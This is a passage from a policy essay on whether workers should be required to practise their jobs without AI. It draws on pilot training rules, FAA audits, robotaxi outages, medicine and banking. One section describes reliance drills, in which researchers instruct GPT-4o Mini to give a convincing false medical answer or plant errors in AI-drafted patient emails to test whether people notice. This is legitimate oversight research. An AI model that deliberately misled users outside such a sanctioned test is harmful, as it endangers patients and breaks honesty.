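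Under the proposal, a plant would first list the conditions that should make it stop trusting the AI. These include corrupted sensor data, controls that start to swing back and forth after the AI changes them, and a process nearing its safety limits. People's judgement can also be a trigger, such as when an operator sees readings that contradict the AI's advice or security staff suspect an intrusion. Any one of these is enough reason to switch the AI off or restrict it to giving advice.

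The plant would also name the people who can give the order. An operator at the controls could declare an AI emergency without waiting for a distant technical team. The shift supervisor would decide how long to keep the AI off, perhaps 24 to 72 hours, and whether to shut the unit down. Security staff would investigate but could not veto an urgent safety decision.

The next element is a target that an exercise can test, such as having the unit stable and within its limits 30 minutes after losing the AI. Staff would lose only the AI tools and keep their ordinary control screens, alarms, emergency stops and written procedures. The plant would also measure error rates without AI and count how many staff had taken part in AI-off drills, in which people do their normal work without the AI tools.

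The AI would return in stages. Engineers would first find the cause of the problem and check the data and models. The AI would then advise operators while people kept running the unit, and managers would monitor whether operators could still correctly disagree with it.

The essay uses a hypothetical example to show what a drill might reveal. A distillation column has used AI for three years when the AI begins to recommend more aggressive settings, alarms conflict, and the operators switch the AI off. The alarm lists become noisier without the AI to filter them. Newer staff are unsure what the normal settings are, and a junior operator realises that he has only seen the column run without the AI in training slides. Stabilising the column takes considerably longer than the 15 to 30 minutes the team expected.

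This scenario, including the 72-hour and 30-minute figures, is hypothetical and uses no data from a real plant. The argument is stronger for hospitals, which cannot simply stop, than for chemical plants, whose safety systems can bring a unit to a stable state within seconds or tens of seconds. At a chemical plant, the drill would mainly show whether the plant could keep running safely. The essay calls for a testable requirement but does not specify which authority would enforce it.

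### Planting errors in AI advice

A team could pass a 72-hour drill and still accept bad advice whenever the AI is running. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose testing for this with a reliance drill, in which investigators secretly make the AI's advice worse and see whether the user follows it.

They can edit the advice by hand or instruct the AI to mislead. In a demonstration, the researchers told GPT-4o Mini, an OpenAI model, to give a convincing false answer to a medical exam question about a woman with an unusual heart sound. The model answered that she had a narrowed heart valve. Without that instruction, it usually gave the correct answer, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart.

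An organisation first chooses the mistake to use in the drill. If any error in the work would be serious, a small one is enough. If speed matters as well, the mistake must be bad enough that a person working alone would have done better, even if more slowly. The organisation then has to weigh realism against danger. Unannounced drills during normal work are the most realistic, but investigators must be able to stop them before they cause harm. For nuclear command, where misleading a user could be catastrophic, Hunter and colleagues would allow such drills only in a training environment.

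After the drill, investigators correct any harm and explain the exercise to the user. They also look for side effects, since staff may become anxious, start rejecting good advice or turn to AI tools that nobody monitors. People who miss a planted mistake get a warning, and those who keep missing them take a training course. If many people fail, the organisation may redesign the work or remove the AI.

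In the paper's medical example, also hypothetical, doctors use AI to draft replies to patients' emails. In about one email in a thousand, the AI would deliberately include a small but medically important error. If the doctor tried to send the draft, the system would block it and flag the doctor as possibly over-reliant. Doctors could suspend the drills when a patient needed an urgent reply. A doctor who answered 5,000 emails a year would meet about five planted errors. Results from across a large hospital might reveal a pattern, but five errors a year provide very little evidence for grading one doctor.

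The result can also be hard to interpret. The researchers define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A doctor who sends a faulty email may have known the right answer but failed to check the draft, or may not have known it. These problems need different remedies, and only a test without the AI can distinguish them. Gan and Gan recommend testing the same people with and without the automated checker, on new cases with known answers. They would also count false alarms, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. They suggest requiring a minimum amount of checking without the automated system to keep people in practice between tests, and a period of supervised work for anyone who falls below it. Both ideas come from the rules for nuclear reactor operators.

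Hunter and colleagues outline a trial to test whether drills work, but report no results. About 150 medical students would answer exam questions with no AI, with AI, or with AI whose advice contained one or two planted errors, followed by feedback. The researchers could then see whether the drills made students less likely to follow bad advice, and whether they also made students too suspicious of good advice.

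Companies already send employees fake scam emails to see who falls for them. The researchers think that insurance costs, reputation and legal duties could give companies similar reasons to run reliance drills. If so, some employers would test their staff without being forced to, which weakens the case for requiring the tests where a mistake would cost the employer a lot of money.

### Practice without AI in medicine

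Several proposals for regular practice without AI come from medicine. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, suggest that clinicians do a minimum amount of work without AI. The group includes members of Lufthansa's flight safety department. Hospitals could set quotas of cases for clinicians to handle unaided and use the results as a baseline to help them see whether the clinicians or the AI were getting worse. They could also track how often clinicians agree with the AI, to look for complacency.

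Ong and colleagues note that the UK's diabetic eye screening programme regularly measures how well its staff grade images, but that such benchmarking is not routine for doctors who have passed their specialty exams. They accurately describe pilots as "encouraged" to fly by hand on ordinary flights. The quotas they propose would go further than the FAA's advice on hand flying, though they do not suggest a number.

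The group also proposes unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI where its use has become routine. These breaks test whether clinicians can do the work without AI. The group cites Hunter and colleagues for the idea, but their reliance drill keeps the AI running and tests whether clinicians notice its mistakes. In comments published by HTN (2026), a health technology news site, Ong compared medicine's position to aviation's early mistake of "placing too much faith in the machine while losing critical skills".

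Trainees may never acquire the skills. Ong and colleagues suggest restricting their access to AI until they have basic clinical competence. Singh and colleagues list related measures, such as handling a minimum number of cases before getting access, or committing to a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. They add that the oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. These measures build or protect skill, but they don't test whether someone still has it years later.

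Professional bodies have made similar recommendations. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, calls for periodic "AI-off" practice to preserve independent reasoning. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an editorial in which the World Federation for Ultrasound in Medicine and Biology recommends that training preserve the ability to scan and interpret images unaided. The same review finds no direct evidence that sonographers have lost skill through AI, so the ultrasound recommendation is a precaution.

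*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons, considers a different requirement, certifying surgeons to use particular AI tools. To qualify, they would need to understand a tool's limits and know when to override it. This would make them better supervisors of the AI, but a surgeon who last operated without AI years ago could still hold the certificate.

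### Turning practice into a duty

The July article from the World Economic Forum comes closer to proposing a rule. It argues that laws on human oversight should require "a demonstrated ability to override the system", not just the presence of a reviewer. It also says practice without AI should be "an institutional requirement, not an individual's good intention". Overriding a system could mean catching its mistake, doing the work in its place, or both. The article does not specify the test, how often people would take it or who would judge it.

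To support the idea, the article says that pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot. US airline pilots do have to fly certain tasks by hand in simulator training, but on ordinary flights the practice is voluntary. The aviation example therefore supports compulsory exercises in simulation more strongly than compulsory practice during everyday work.

Some lawmakers have begun to address the competence of reviewers. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026), Malaysia has proposed a right to human review by someone authorised and competent to reject the AI's decision. A Vietnamese law that took effect in March 2026 bans obstructing or disabling the means people use to control AI. The article infers that a company might break this law by letting its staff's judgement deteriorate, but that reading goes well beyond the ban.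 A duty to employ competent reviewers also doesn't settle how anyone would check their competence.

### When delegation becomes hard to reverse

Supporters also worry that people will slowly lose authority and ability over decades as AI becomes the default way of making decisions. Some writers on AI safety call this gradual disempowerment. People may still officially be in charge, but they become less able to do anything except accept what the AI recommends.

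*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a process in which firms adopt a technology because it is efficient, their workers lose the skills it replaces, and the firms then rely on the technology even more. The paper suggests that if people handed decisions to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans), they might eventually become less capable of making those decisions themselves in the same way.

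Taking work back from AI gets harder as skills disappear. The quick recovery in Gan and Gan's model depends on someone still being able to teach the work. Shabad describes organisations whose experienced staff are retiring while junior staff learn to use the tools but not to do the analysis behind them. If such an organisation later wanted to stop using an AI system, it might no longer employ anyone who could train people to take over the work.

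Supporters see this as a reason to start testing while the AI works well and experienced staff are still there. A periodic test could reveal the decline early enough for those staff to pass on what they know. This argument is more speculative than the one about outages, and it doesn't justify preserving every skill. The World Economic Forum's July article itself mentions that calculators dulled mental arithmetic, and few people would want a law to reverse that. The concern about disempowerment applies most strongly to the skills people would need to reject an AI system's decisions or manage without it.

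## The case against extending the aviation rules to other sectors

People who accept that unused skills fade can still oppose a law that makes workers prove those skills. One objection is that the pilot rules depend on features of aviation that most other work lacks. Another is that a trained person is often a poor backup for a machine, so organisations would do more good by spending the money for practice on better machines. These objections need separate answers, because a sector could resemble aviation in every way and still gain more from a backup computer than from practice.

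### Six conditions that pilots meet

The rules for airline pilots rely on six conditions:

- each pilot holds a licence that an authority can withdraw;
- one regulator in each country sets the rules, within shared international standards;
- the skill is a defined manual task, with a standard that separates a pass from a fail;
- regulators approve simulators in which pilots can safely practise dangerous tasks;
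- the workforce is small enough to test one person at a time;
- independent investigators study crashes, which gave the FAA a list of accidents to weigh against the cost of its rule.

The table applies these conditions to a radiologist who reads medical scans, a bank fraud analyst who investigates suspicious payments, and a benefits caseworker who decides whether people qualify for public support.

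| Condition | Radiologist | Fraud analyst | Benefits caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Yes, as a doctor | Usually none | Usually none |
| One regulator, international standards | Partly: national or state bodies license doctors, but medicine has no equivalent of ICAO | No: financial regulators supervise the bank, not the analyst | No: the agency that employs caseworkers often runs the programme too |
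| Defined task with a pass mark | Largely: reading a scan unaided | Only for single cases: nobody can screen every payment by hand | Partly: some decisions follow written rules, others need discretion |
| Approved simulator | Nearly: old scans with confirmed diagnoses | Partly: old cases, though fraudsters change their methods | Partly: past or invented claims |
| Small workforce | Yes | Unclear: banks define the job differently | No: many staff in many offices |
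| Investigated failures | Rarely: errors emerge late, one patient at a time | Banks can count losses but seldom publish the causes | Sometimes: public inquiries into failed systems |

Radiologists are the closest equivalent to pilots. A hospital could give a radiologist old scans, switch off the AI and count the abnormalities she misses and the false alarms she raises. But medicine lacks aviation's record of accidents. When an airliner crashes, everyone knows that day, and investigators later publish a probable cause. A missed tumour may be discovered a year later or never. Even then, it is hard to tell whether the doctor had lost skill, was tired or was reading a scan that most of her colleagues would also have misread.

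A pilot who disconnects the autopilot can take over its job, but a fraud analyst could not take over from fraud software. The software scores every payment as it happens, and analysts look only at the few it flags. No amount of practice would let them check all the others. The analysts' part of the job is also changing. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026) describes AI agents as increasingly embedded in fraud detection and payments at major banks. A regulator that wrote a manual test for fraud analysts would have to keep rewriting it.

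Marking a caseworker's decision against the written rules is easier, but testing every caseworker would take an enormous amount of work, and even airlines, with far fewer people to test, complained about cost. The known failures also don't clearly show a need for such a test. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which unlawfully raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their annual income, led to a royal commission. The main fault was the method of calculation, which practice in working out benefits by hand would not have corrected.

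### Testing the organisation instead of each worker

These differences rule out a copy of the pilot's checkride for most workers, but they are a weaker argument against requiring some practice without AI. Radiologists meet most of the conditions, as do some workers whose regulators already test them, such as nuclear reactor operators.

Aviation did not have all six conditions in place at the start either. The FAA issued its rule on stall and upset training before ICAO had a matching standard and before most of the necessary simulators were ready. The crashes that dominated the FAA's estimate of benefits were not clear cases of pilots losing skill through automation. Supporters can reasonably say that critics ask more of medicine than anyone asked of aviation, but critics could equally reply that the aviation rule was always a weak precedent.

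The individual licence also matters less than it seems to, because Part 121 governs airlines. When a pilot fails a proficiency check, the immediate result is that the airline cannot use that pilot. A similar rule could stop a hospital from counting a doctor towards its emergency cover until she had passed a test without AI, even if she kept her licence.

A regulator could test a bank's whole operation, for example by requiring it to keep processing payments, with fraud losses below a set limit, for a day without its AI tools. The bank would decide whom to train and which simpler checks to fall back on, such as a limit on transfers to new recipients.

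Some financial regulators already favour holding the organisation responsible. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, a Risk.net article, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process in which they use generative AI. The World Economic Forum article on human judgement reports that guidelines proposed in Singapore would hold boards and senior managers responsible for AI decisions about lending, risk and fraud. A drill would give those managers something to show a regulator besides a written policy.

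However, an organisation can pass a test with one well-drilled team even if most of its staff could not do the work. That may be acceptable at a bank, where one team can cover for everyone, but it is less acceptable in a hospital at night, when the fallback is whichever doctor is on duty.

### Why a person may be the wrong backup

Even a workable test may not be worth running, because if an AI system makes fewer mistakes than an unaided person, practising on real cases means accepting extra mistakes. When the system fails, someone who takes over with little warning may also do worse than a simple automatic backup. Bainbridge's account of operators who lose their skill by watching a system is a reason for more practice, but also for designing systems that never need a person to take over suddenly.

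Regulators have voiced doubts about human review in particular. The executives in the Risk.net article said that human oversight of individual outputs was an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a speech reported by Computer Weekly that relying on a person to oversee everything AI agents do was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated governance might be needed. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, reported that industry participants had told the Bank that traditional controls were under strain as AI moved into firms' core processes. The Asian Banker interprets an FSB consultation of June 2026 as pointing banks towards using AI to monitor AI.

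Their doubts concern people who check an AI system's outputs one at a time, where even a highly skilled reviewer would fall behind a fast agent. The same people might still be able to run a reduced service with the agent switched off. But the doubts weaken one argument for testing, that skilled staff will catch the AI's errors during normal running.

Human review can still work where each decision gets a person's attention. The World Economic Forum article describes a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in roughly 640 cases, or about 2 percent. They were right in nearly nine out of ten of these, and the AI alone would have missed hundreds of blood clots. The study doesn't show how well the radiologists would have read the scans without the tool. Its figures also cover only disagreements, so they don't show how often radiologists accepted a wrong answer.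 The same article cites a review of other research, which found that wrong advice from a machine raised the number of incorrect human decisions by about a quarter.

### A second AI supplier

The cheapest alternative to human practice may be a contract with another AI company. Suppose a bank's supplier is down 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If a second supplier is equally reliable and fails independently, both will be down together for less than an hour a year, a reduction that few training programmes could match.

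The result depends heavily on the assumption that the suppliers' outages are unrelated. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as the same cloud provider, both will be down at the same time for more than nine hours a year. This example is invented, but several of the largest chatbots did have problems at once on 3 September 2026. Two models that learned from similar data may also make similar mistakes, which downtime figures don't capture. A backup built on a different principle, such as fixed limits on payments, is less likely to fail for the same reason as the AI, though it is usually cruder.

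A second supplier can therefore reduce the need for human fallback without removing it. Whether the remaining need justifies training people depends on how much harm nine hours of outage would do. Training is obviously not justified for a marketing department, but it may well be for an emergency department.

### Flying airliners with fewer pilots

People in aviation also disagree about replacing a human backup with a machine. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long-haul flights need fewer pilots. European rules currently require two pilots on all jets in commercial service.

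The proposal relies on automation that keeps working through more kinds of failure. Aviación al Día (2023) cited an industry source who said that an Airbus A350 adapted for such flights would have extra automatic protection against fire and engine failure, and that its autopilot would remain available in more circumstances. A more ambitious version, which Fortune (2022) attributed to EASA, would detect when a lone pilot was incapacitated and land the aircraft at a preselected airport.

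EASA commissioned a study of whether having one pilot at the controls during cruise could be as safe as having two. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on literature reviews, interviews with industry, a large survey and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. Under the concept studied, the resting pilot could be away from the controls for up to 150 minutes, including time to wake up and receive a briefing. The autopilot had to be on throughout, and the pilot flying alone had to call the other back if certain failures occurred.

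The sleeping pilot turned out to be slow to take over. Earlier research had found that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. The procedure barred the returning pilot from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants in one experiment found this hard to follow, and several called a fixed waiting time unrealistic. In an emergency such as a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, the resting pilot would typically have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask.

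The lone pilot was also at risk. Four-fifths of the crews in the fatigue experiment reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. A simulation study suggested that a colleague in the next seat takes an average of 90 seconds to notice that a pilot is incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could detect incapacitation as reliably, especially when the signs were subtle. A cabin crew member could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

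Cross-checking, in which each pilot checks the other's decisions, was the hardest function to replace. In one simulated emergency, the lone pilot chose the wrong diversion airport and didn't correct the mistake until the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. An aircraft system could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no existing technology that could check them all.

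The researchers concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. This does not prove that the idea is dangerous. The manufacturers had not supplied details of some planned systems, so the researchers could not judge how well those would work. At least one experiment had few participants. Crews whose rest ended early handled an engine fire as well as other crews did, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

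In a study by Rutten and colleagues, participants thought a lone pilot could complete all the recovery actions in a complex failure only if the autopilot was still available, and the workload could become high. The researchers judged that automation could not yet replace the second pilot in handling such failures, and they found no substitute for a colleague who questions bad decisions. The need for a working autopilot gives some support to critics of manual practice, because it suggests spending on autopilots that keep working through a failure. But the study does not support cutting practice in judgement, which the standard proficiency check already covers less well than aircraft handling.

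EASA has not abandoned the idea of smaller crews, but it will first concentrate on using new cockpit technology in flights with two pilots, and will consider smaller crews only if data from those flights show a safety benefit. Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* reports that the agency's original target was 2027. Other sectors could follow the same order. A hospital that wanted to rely on a second AI system instead of practised radiologists could first run the system alongside them, and reduce their practice only if the results justified it.

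Pilots' unions oppose smaller crews under any timetable. A working paper for the 2025 Assembly of ICAO argued that automation should be a resource for crews, "not a replacement". In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign. In its announcement, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, said that two pilots check each other's work, share the workload in an emergency and can take over from each other. The unions have jobs to protect, but the EASA study supports each of these points.

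For 40 years the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let one pilot fly certain small Cessna Citation jets that it had certified for two. That permission ended on 29 September 2026 (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*), affecting about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The German report *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) attributes the decision to widespread breaches of the operating conditions and to fatal accidents. These jets are a poor guide to what a modern airliner's automation could do, but they show that permission to work without a human backup usually comes with conditions, and that somebody has to check whether operators meet them.

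### Cars that stop when they are in doubt

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so its basic fallback is to stop. Stopping makes sense for a single car at the side of a quiet street. Two incidents show what can happen when many cars stop together.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, said in a filing with the state regulator that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross. The cars wait until someone answers. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests rose far above normal and answers took longer to arrive.

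According to a company statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the backlog added to congestion. The centre noted that some stopped taxis were blocking others. LexisNexis' *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* describes cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on before the company halted the service. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist, called the failure "entirely foreseeable" in a post quoted by Smart Cities Dive.

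Waymo had remote staff as a human fallback, but during the outage there were too few of them to answer all the requests that arrived at once. Nothing suggests that they lacked skill, and testing each person's ability would not have exposed the shortage. A drill for the whole organisation might have, if it had simulated a citywide failure.

The second incident began on the evening of 31 March 2026, when more than a hundred driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze in Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Police suspected a system failure, and Caixin Global (2026) reported that the failure had triggered safety stops. The Republic reported that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

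Caixin Global reported minor collisions but no injuries, so stopping may have been safer than letting a hundred faulty cars drive on. But stopping failed as a backup for the transport service, because one fault disabled all the affected cars at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the more serious possibility that hundreds of stopped taxis could block roads during an earthquake, flood or fire.

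How well a safe stop would work in other sectors depends on whether the work can wait. A radiology department can leave routine scans until the AI is working again, but it cannot postpone the brain scan of someone who may be having a stroke. A bank can stop all fraud by blocking every payment, but that would also stop people's wages. The benefits agency may have the best option, because it can keep paying existing claimants last month's amount and correct any errors later. A person would still need to decide claims from new applicants, some of whom have no other income. A practice requirement could therefore cover only the work that cannot wait, which is much less than the whole job.

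### AI tools that build skill

Some people who share the concern about fading skills would rather change how staff use AI every day than withdraw it for a drill. They argue that if an AI tool made its users better at the work, nobody would need to test whether they could still do it. *Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities*, a London School of Economics essay by five of its public administration students, suggests ways to design work with this aim. It draws partly on conversations with staff at the Bank of England.

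The students suggest having people tackle a problem before they see the AI's answer, an idea Singh and colleagues also list. They also suggest that staff compare their own work with an AI-assisted version, and that junior employees keep doing some basic tasks themselves. The students are wary of work that AI brings to about 90 percent of the required standard, because it feels complete but people often develop their judgement while working on the last tenth.

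This approach has advantages over AI-off drills because the practice is part of ordinary work and the AI can still catch a mistake before it harms anyone. But the students don't report testing their suggestions, and the habit could easily disappear under a deadline because reading the AI's answer first is quicker.

Their essay also gives a good reason to keep testing, which is that people can stay confident while their skill declines and may discover the gap only when they need the skill. They therefore prefer reviews by whole teams to self-assessment. They add that public bodies often list the skills their staff should have, but few appear to monitor whether those skills are fading. An employer that believed its AI tools were building skill would have to test staff without the tools to find out whether it was right. Good results could then justify longer gaps between tests, much as the FAA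 lets an airline lengthen the evaluation cycle of an Advanced Qualification Program if the airline can show good reason.

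## Do required training and checks keep pilots able to fly by hand?

Researchers have graded how well airline pilots fly by hand in simulators with the automation switched off. All of these pilots were subject to required training and checks, and no experiment compared them with pilots who were not, so the results don't show whether the requirements maintain the skill. Anyone judging the rules has to infer their effect from the skills that pilots retain, what airlines do in training, and the accident record.

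### Thirty pilots without a flight director

The most worrying grades come from *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010). During recurrent training, 30 pilots from US airlines flew five manoeuvres in a full flight simulator: a take-off, an engine failure at about the last moment when a pilot could still stop on the runway, a holding pattern, an instrument approach and a missed approach. They had no autothrottle, flight director or map display, so they worked out their path from the basic instruments, which pilots call flying on raw data. Gillen used the pilots' First Look grades, which they received for flying the manoeuvres before any briefing or practice.

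A check pilot marked each manoeuvre from 1 to 5. A 4 met the standard for an airline transport pilot certificate, which US airline pilots must hold. A 3 meant small deviations that the pilot quickly corrected, and a 2 meant large ones lasting more than ten seconds. The average was below the certificate standard on all five manoeuvres, ranging from 3.2 for take-offs to about 2.4 for holding patterns.

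The pilots rated their own skills more highly. Eighty percent strongly agreed that they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, and all the pilots agreed at least somewhat that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach on raw data. Yet 79 percent agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined. Many apparently knew their skills had declined but believed they were still good enough. Their hand flying may not have helped much, because a pilot who flies by hand but follows the flight director's cues gets little practice at working out what to do without them.

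Gillen tested each pilot only once, so the grades show a low level of skill but not how far it had fallen. The study also covered a narrow part of the job. It did not test professional pilots' overall flying skills, which *Degradation of Piloting Skills* (Gillen, 2008), the thesis on this research, describes as "both safe and highly competent". Failures that leave a crew with only basic instruments are rare. One airline in the study had two in ten years, and both crews landed safely.

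These results can support either side of the argument about mandates. All 30 pilots worked under the required system of training and checks, but that system let them use the flight director for most tasks, so supporters can say that a skill lapsed because nobody required it. Critics can reply that every full proficiency check includes an engine failure on take-off, yet the pilots' average on that exercise was no higher than 3.2 once they lost their usual displays. Gillen expected more training and practice to be enough to retain the skills, but did not give the pilots extra practice and retest them.

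### Does recent practice make a difference?

If practice on ordinary flights preserves skill, pilots who take off and land more often should fly better by hand. Gillen compared 18 narrow-body pilots with 12 wide-body pilots. Both groups flew similar hours, but in a typical 20 hours a narrow-body pilot might make 12 to 15 take-offs and landings, while a wide-body pilot would make two. The two groups' grades did not differ significantly, though a comparison this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

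*Flying the Needles* (2016) describes a larger experiment, in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand on raw data. It tested whether long-haul crews, who make few flights a month and use automation heavily, were losing skill through lack of practice. The researchers concluded that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. Random selection strengthened the study because pilots who doubt their own flying may be less willing to volunteer. The finding is consistent with a 1995 simulator experiment, in which pilots accustomed to automation strayed further from the ideal flight path than other pilots.

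Comparisons like these support the claim that unused skill fades, which is the first step in the argument for requiring practice. But pilots who fly different aircraft may also differ in age, training and early experience, and a single test cannot fully separate the effects of those differences from the effect of recent practice. The results also don't show how many hours of hand flying would be enough, which a regulator would need to know before setting a quota.

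Asking pilots about their skills is easier than testing them, but less reliable. In a 1998 Australian survey that Gillen cites, 43 percent of pilots said their manual flying had got worse after they moved to more automated aircraft. The pilots Gillen studied correctly saw that their skills had room to improve, but misjudged whether they could still meet the standard.

### Steering the aircraft and knowing where it is

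In 2014, NASA researchers separately tested the physical and mental sides of manual flying in 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General later cited the study.

The pilots first flew in a simulator with different amounts of automation. During the arrival, they kept to their assigned course, speed and altitude about as well by hand as with the autopilot, and the differences were not statistically significant. They had more trouble with the missed approach, which is busier. When they flew it by hand, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 2 of 32 cases with the flight director and autothrottle on, and in 12 of 32 with both off.

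The researchers then took away the flight management computer, so pilots had to navigate with older radio beacons and a paper chart. They also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally identify them. Pilots now made many more serious errors.

| Error | Pilots who made it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 |
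| Did not fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 |
| Did not set the correct final approach course | 4 |
| Descended below the minimum altitude for the approach | 3 |
| Followed a faulty altimeter away from the assigned altitude | 12 |
| Followed a faulty heading indicator off course | 6 |
| Set off the stall warning while the airspeed readings were wrong | 15 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without a significant error. When instruments failed, nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not compare the suspect instrument with the others. When the airspeed readings were false, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

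The test was harsher than a real flight. The other pilot in the cockpit worked for the researchers and was told not to point out mistakes, and on a real flight the warnings would usually work. None of the 16 pilots regularly practised navigating by radio beacon alone. The sample was also small and made up of volunteers, which limits how far the numbers apply to other pilots. But the choice of pilots is less likely to explain why steering was good and navigation was poor, because the same people did both.

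It also fits a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to a set standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' control of the aircraft had held up well, but their memory of procedures had deteriorated significantly. Airline pilots keep flying between training sessions, so the four months cannot be compared directly with the 24-month interval for most extended envelope training. Still, two years is a long time to retain mental skills that pilots don't use on ordinary flights.

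In the 2014 study, seven of the 16 pilots said that they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training, but they handled the three faults no better than the others. The researchers suggested that airlines might have pilots practise only a few familiar failures, which would not prepare them for different ones. Flight without reliable airspeed has since become a required exercise, and the current rule could have the same problem. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because it relies on seven pilots' recollections.

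The researchers also asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and the correlation accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in errors. Pilots who keep following the flight while the computer navigates may therefore retain their navigation skills without flying by hand. If so, better habits of attention could matter more than an exercise every two years. But the correlation doesn't prove this, because weaker navigators may also find navigation less interesting to follow.

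### Emergencies that pilots expect

Pilots can do well in a test because they know what is about to happen. NASA researchers studied this problem in 2013 by giving pilots abnormal events in two forms, the scripted form that airlines often use in training and a less predictable one closer to a real flight. According to the inspector general's summary, the responses pilots learned in training might not carry over well to real flights. The auditors also reported the study's advice that pilots should turn off the automation in training, so that they learn to recognise an abnormal situation without its alerts.

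Candidates in a proficiency check know which engine failures are coming, so they show that they can carry out the response without having to work out what has gone wrong. This is a serious objection to treating a pass as proof that a pilot can take over when automation fails.

The problem seems fixable. In a simulator experiment published in 2018, researchers gave one group of pilots more unpredictable and varied training. That group applied its training better when it later faced an unexpected situation, although the groups had performed about equally in the control tests. Unlike the other experiments, this one changed how pilots trained and measured the result, so it is more direct evidence that training can preserve useful skill. However, it supports varied, surprising exercises, which a rule that only lists manoeuvres does not guarantee. The FAA recommends including surprise in upset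 training, but airlines and their instructors decide how much of it pilots experience.

### What auditors found at nine airlines

Airlines had a lot of freedom before the 2013 training rule took full effect, and the 2016 audit found that they used it very differently. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General examined the policies and training of nine carriers chosen at random from 81. Two discouraged pilots from flying by hand in normal conditions. One of these told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. That sounds much like the FAA's own advice, but the airline's senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

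Simulator training was no more consistent. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots had to fly by hand. One airline emphasised hand flying for first officers, while another encouraged crews to use full automation even in the simulator. Some pilots told the auditors that they rarely used the lowest levels of automation in training, and one evaluator said that most candidates turned on the autopilot early in graded checks. Neither the FAA nor the airlines tracked which exercises pilots flew by hand and which with automation. Most of the nine airlines had not analysed autopilot use on ordinary flights either, so they could not have known how much hand-flying practice their pilots were getting overall.

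The auditors covered only nine airlines, too few to describe the whole industry precisely, and did not measure any pilot's skill. They provide stronger evidence about what happens when a regulator gives advice without checking whether anyone follows it. Three years after the FAA issued its alert encouraging manual flying, some airlines still had policies that worked against it. This favours a binding requirement over a recommendation, at least if the aim is to ensure that pilots practise.

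The auditors were equally concerned about monitoring, which means watching the flight path, the automation and the other pilot's actions. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned it. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess it, beyond listening for remarks pilots are supposed to make aloud. Poor monitoring contributed to the crashes of Asiana flight 214 and Colgan flight 3407. In a 1994 study, the NTSB found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 major accidents involving US flight crews. The 2013 rule required airlines to include monitoring in training, but did not require them to evaluate how well each pilot does it. An airline could therefore meet every hand-flying requirement and still know little about whether its pilots would notice that they needed to take over.

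### The FAA's answer to the auditors

The inspector general recommended that the FAA define measures airlines could use to train and evaluate monitoring, and that it develop standards for deciding whether pilots get enough opportunity to maintain and demonstrate manual flying skills.

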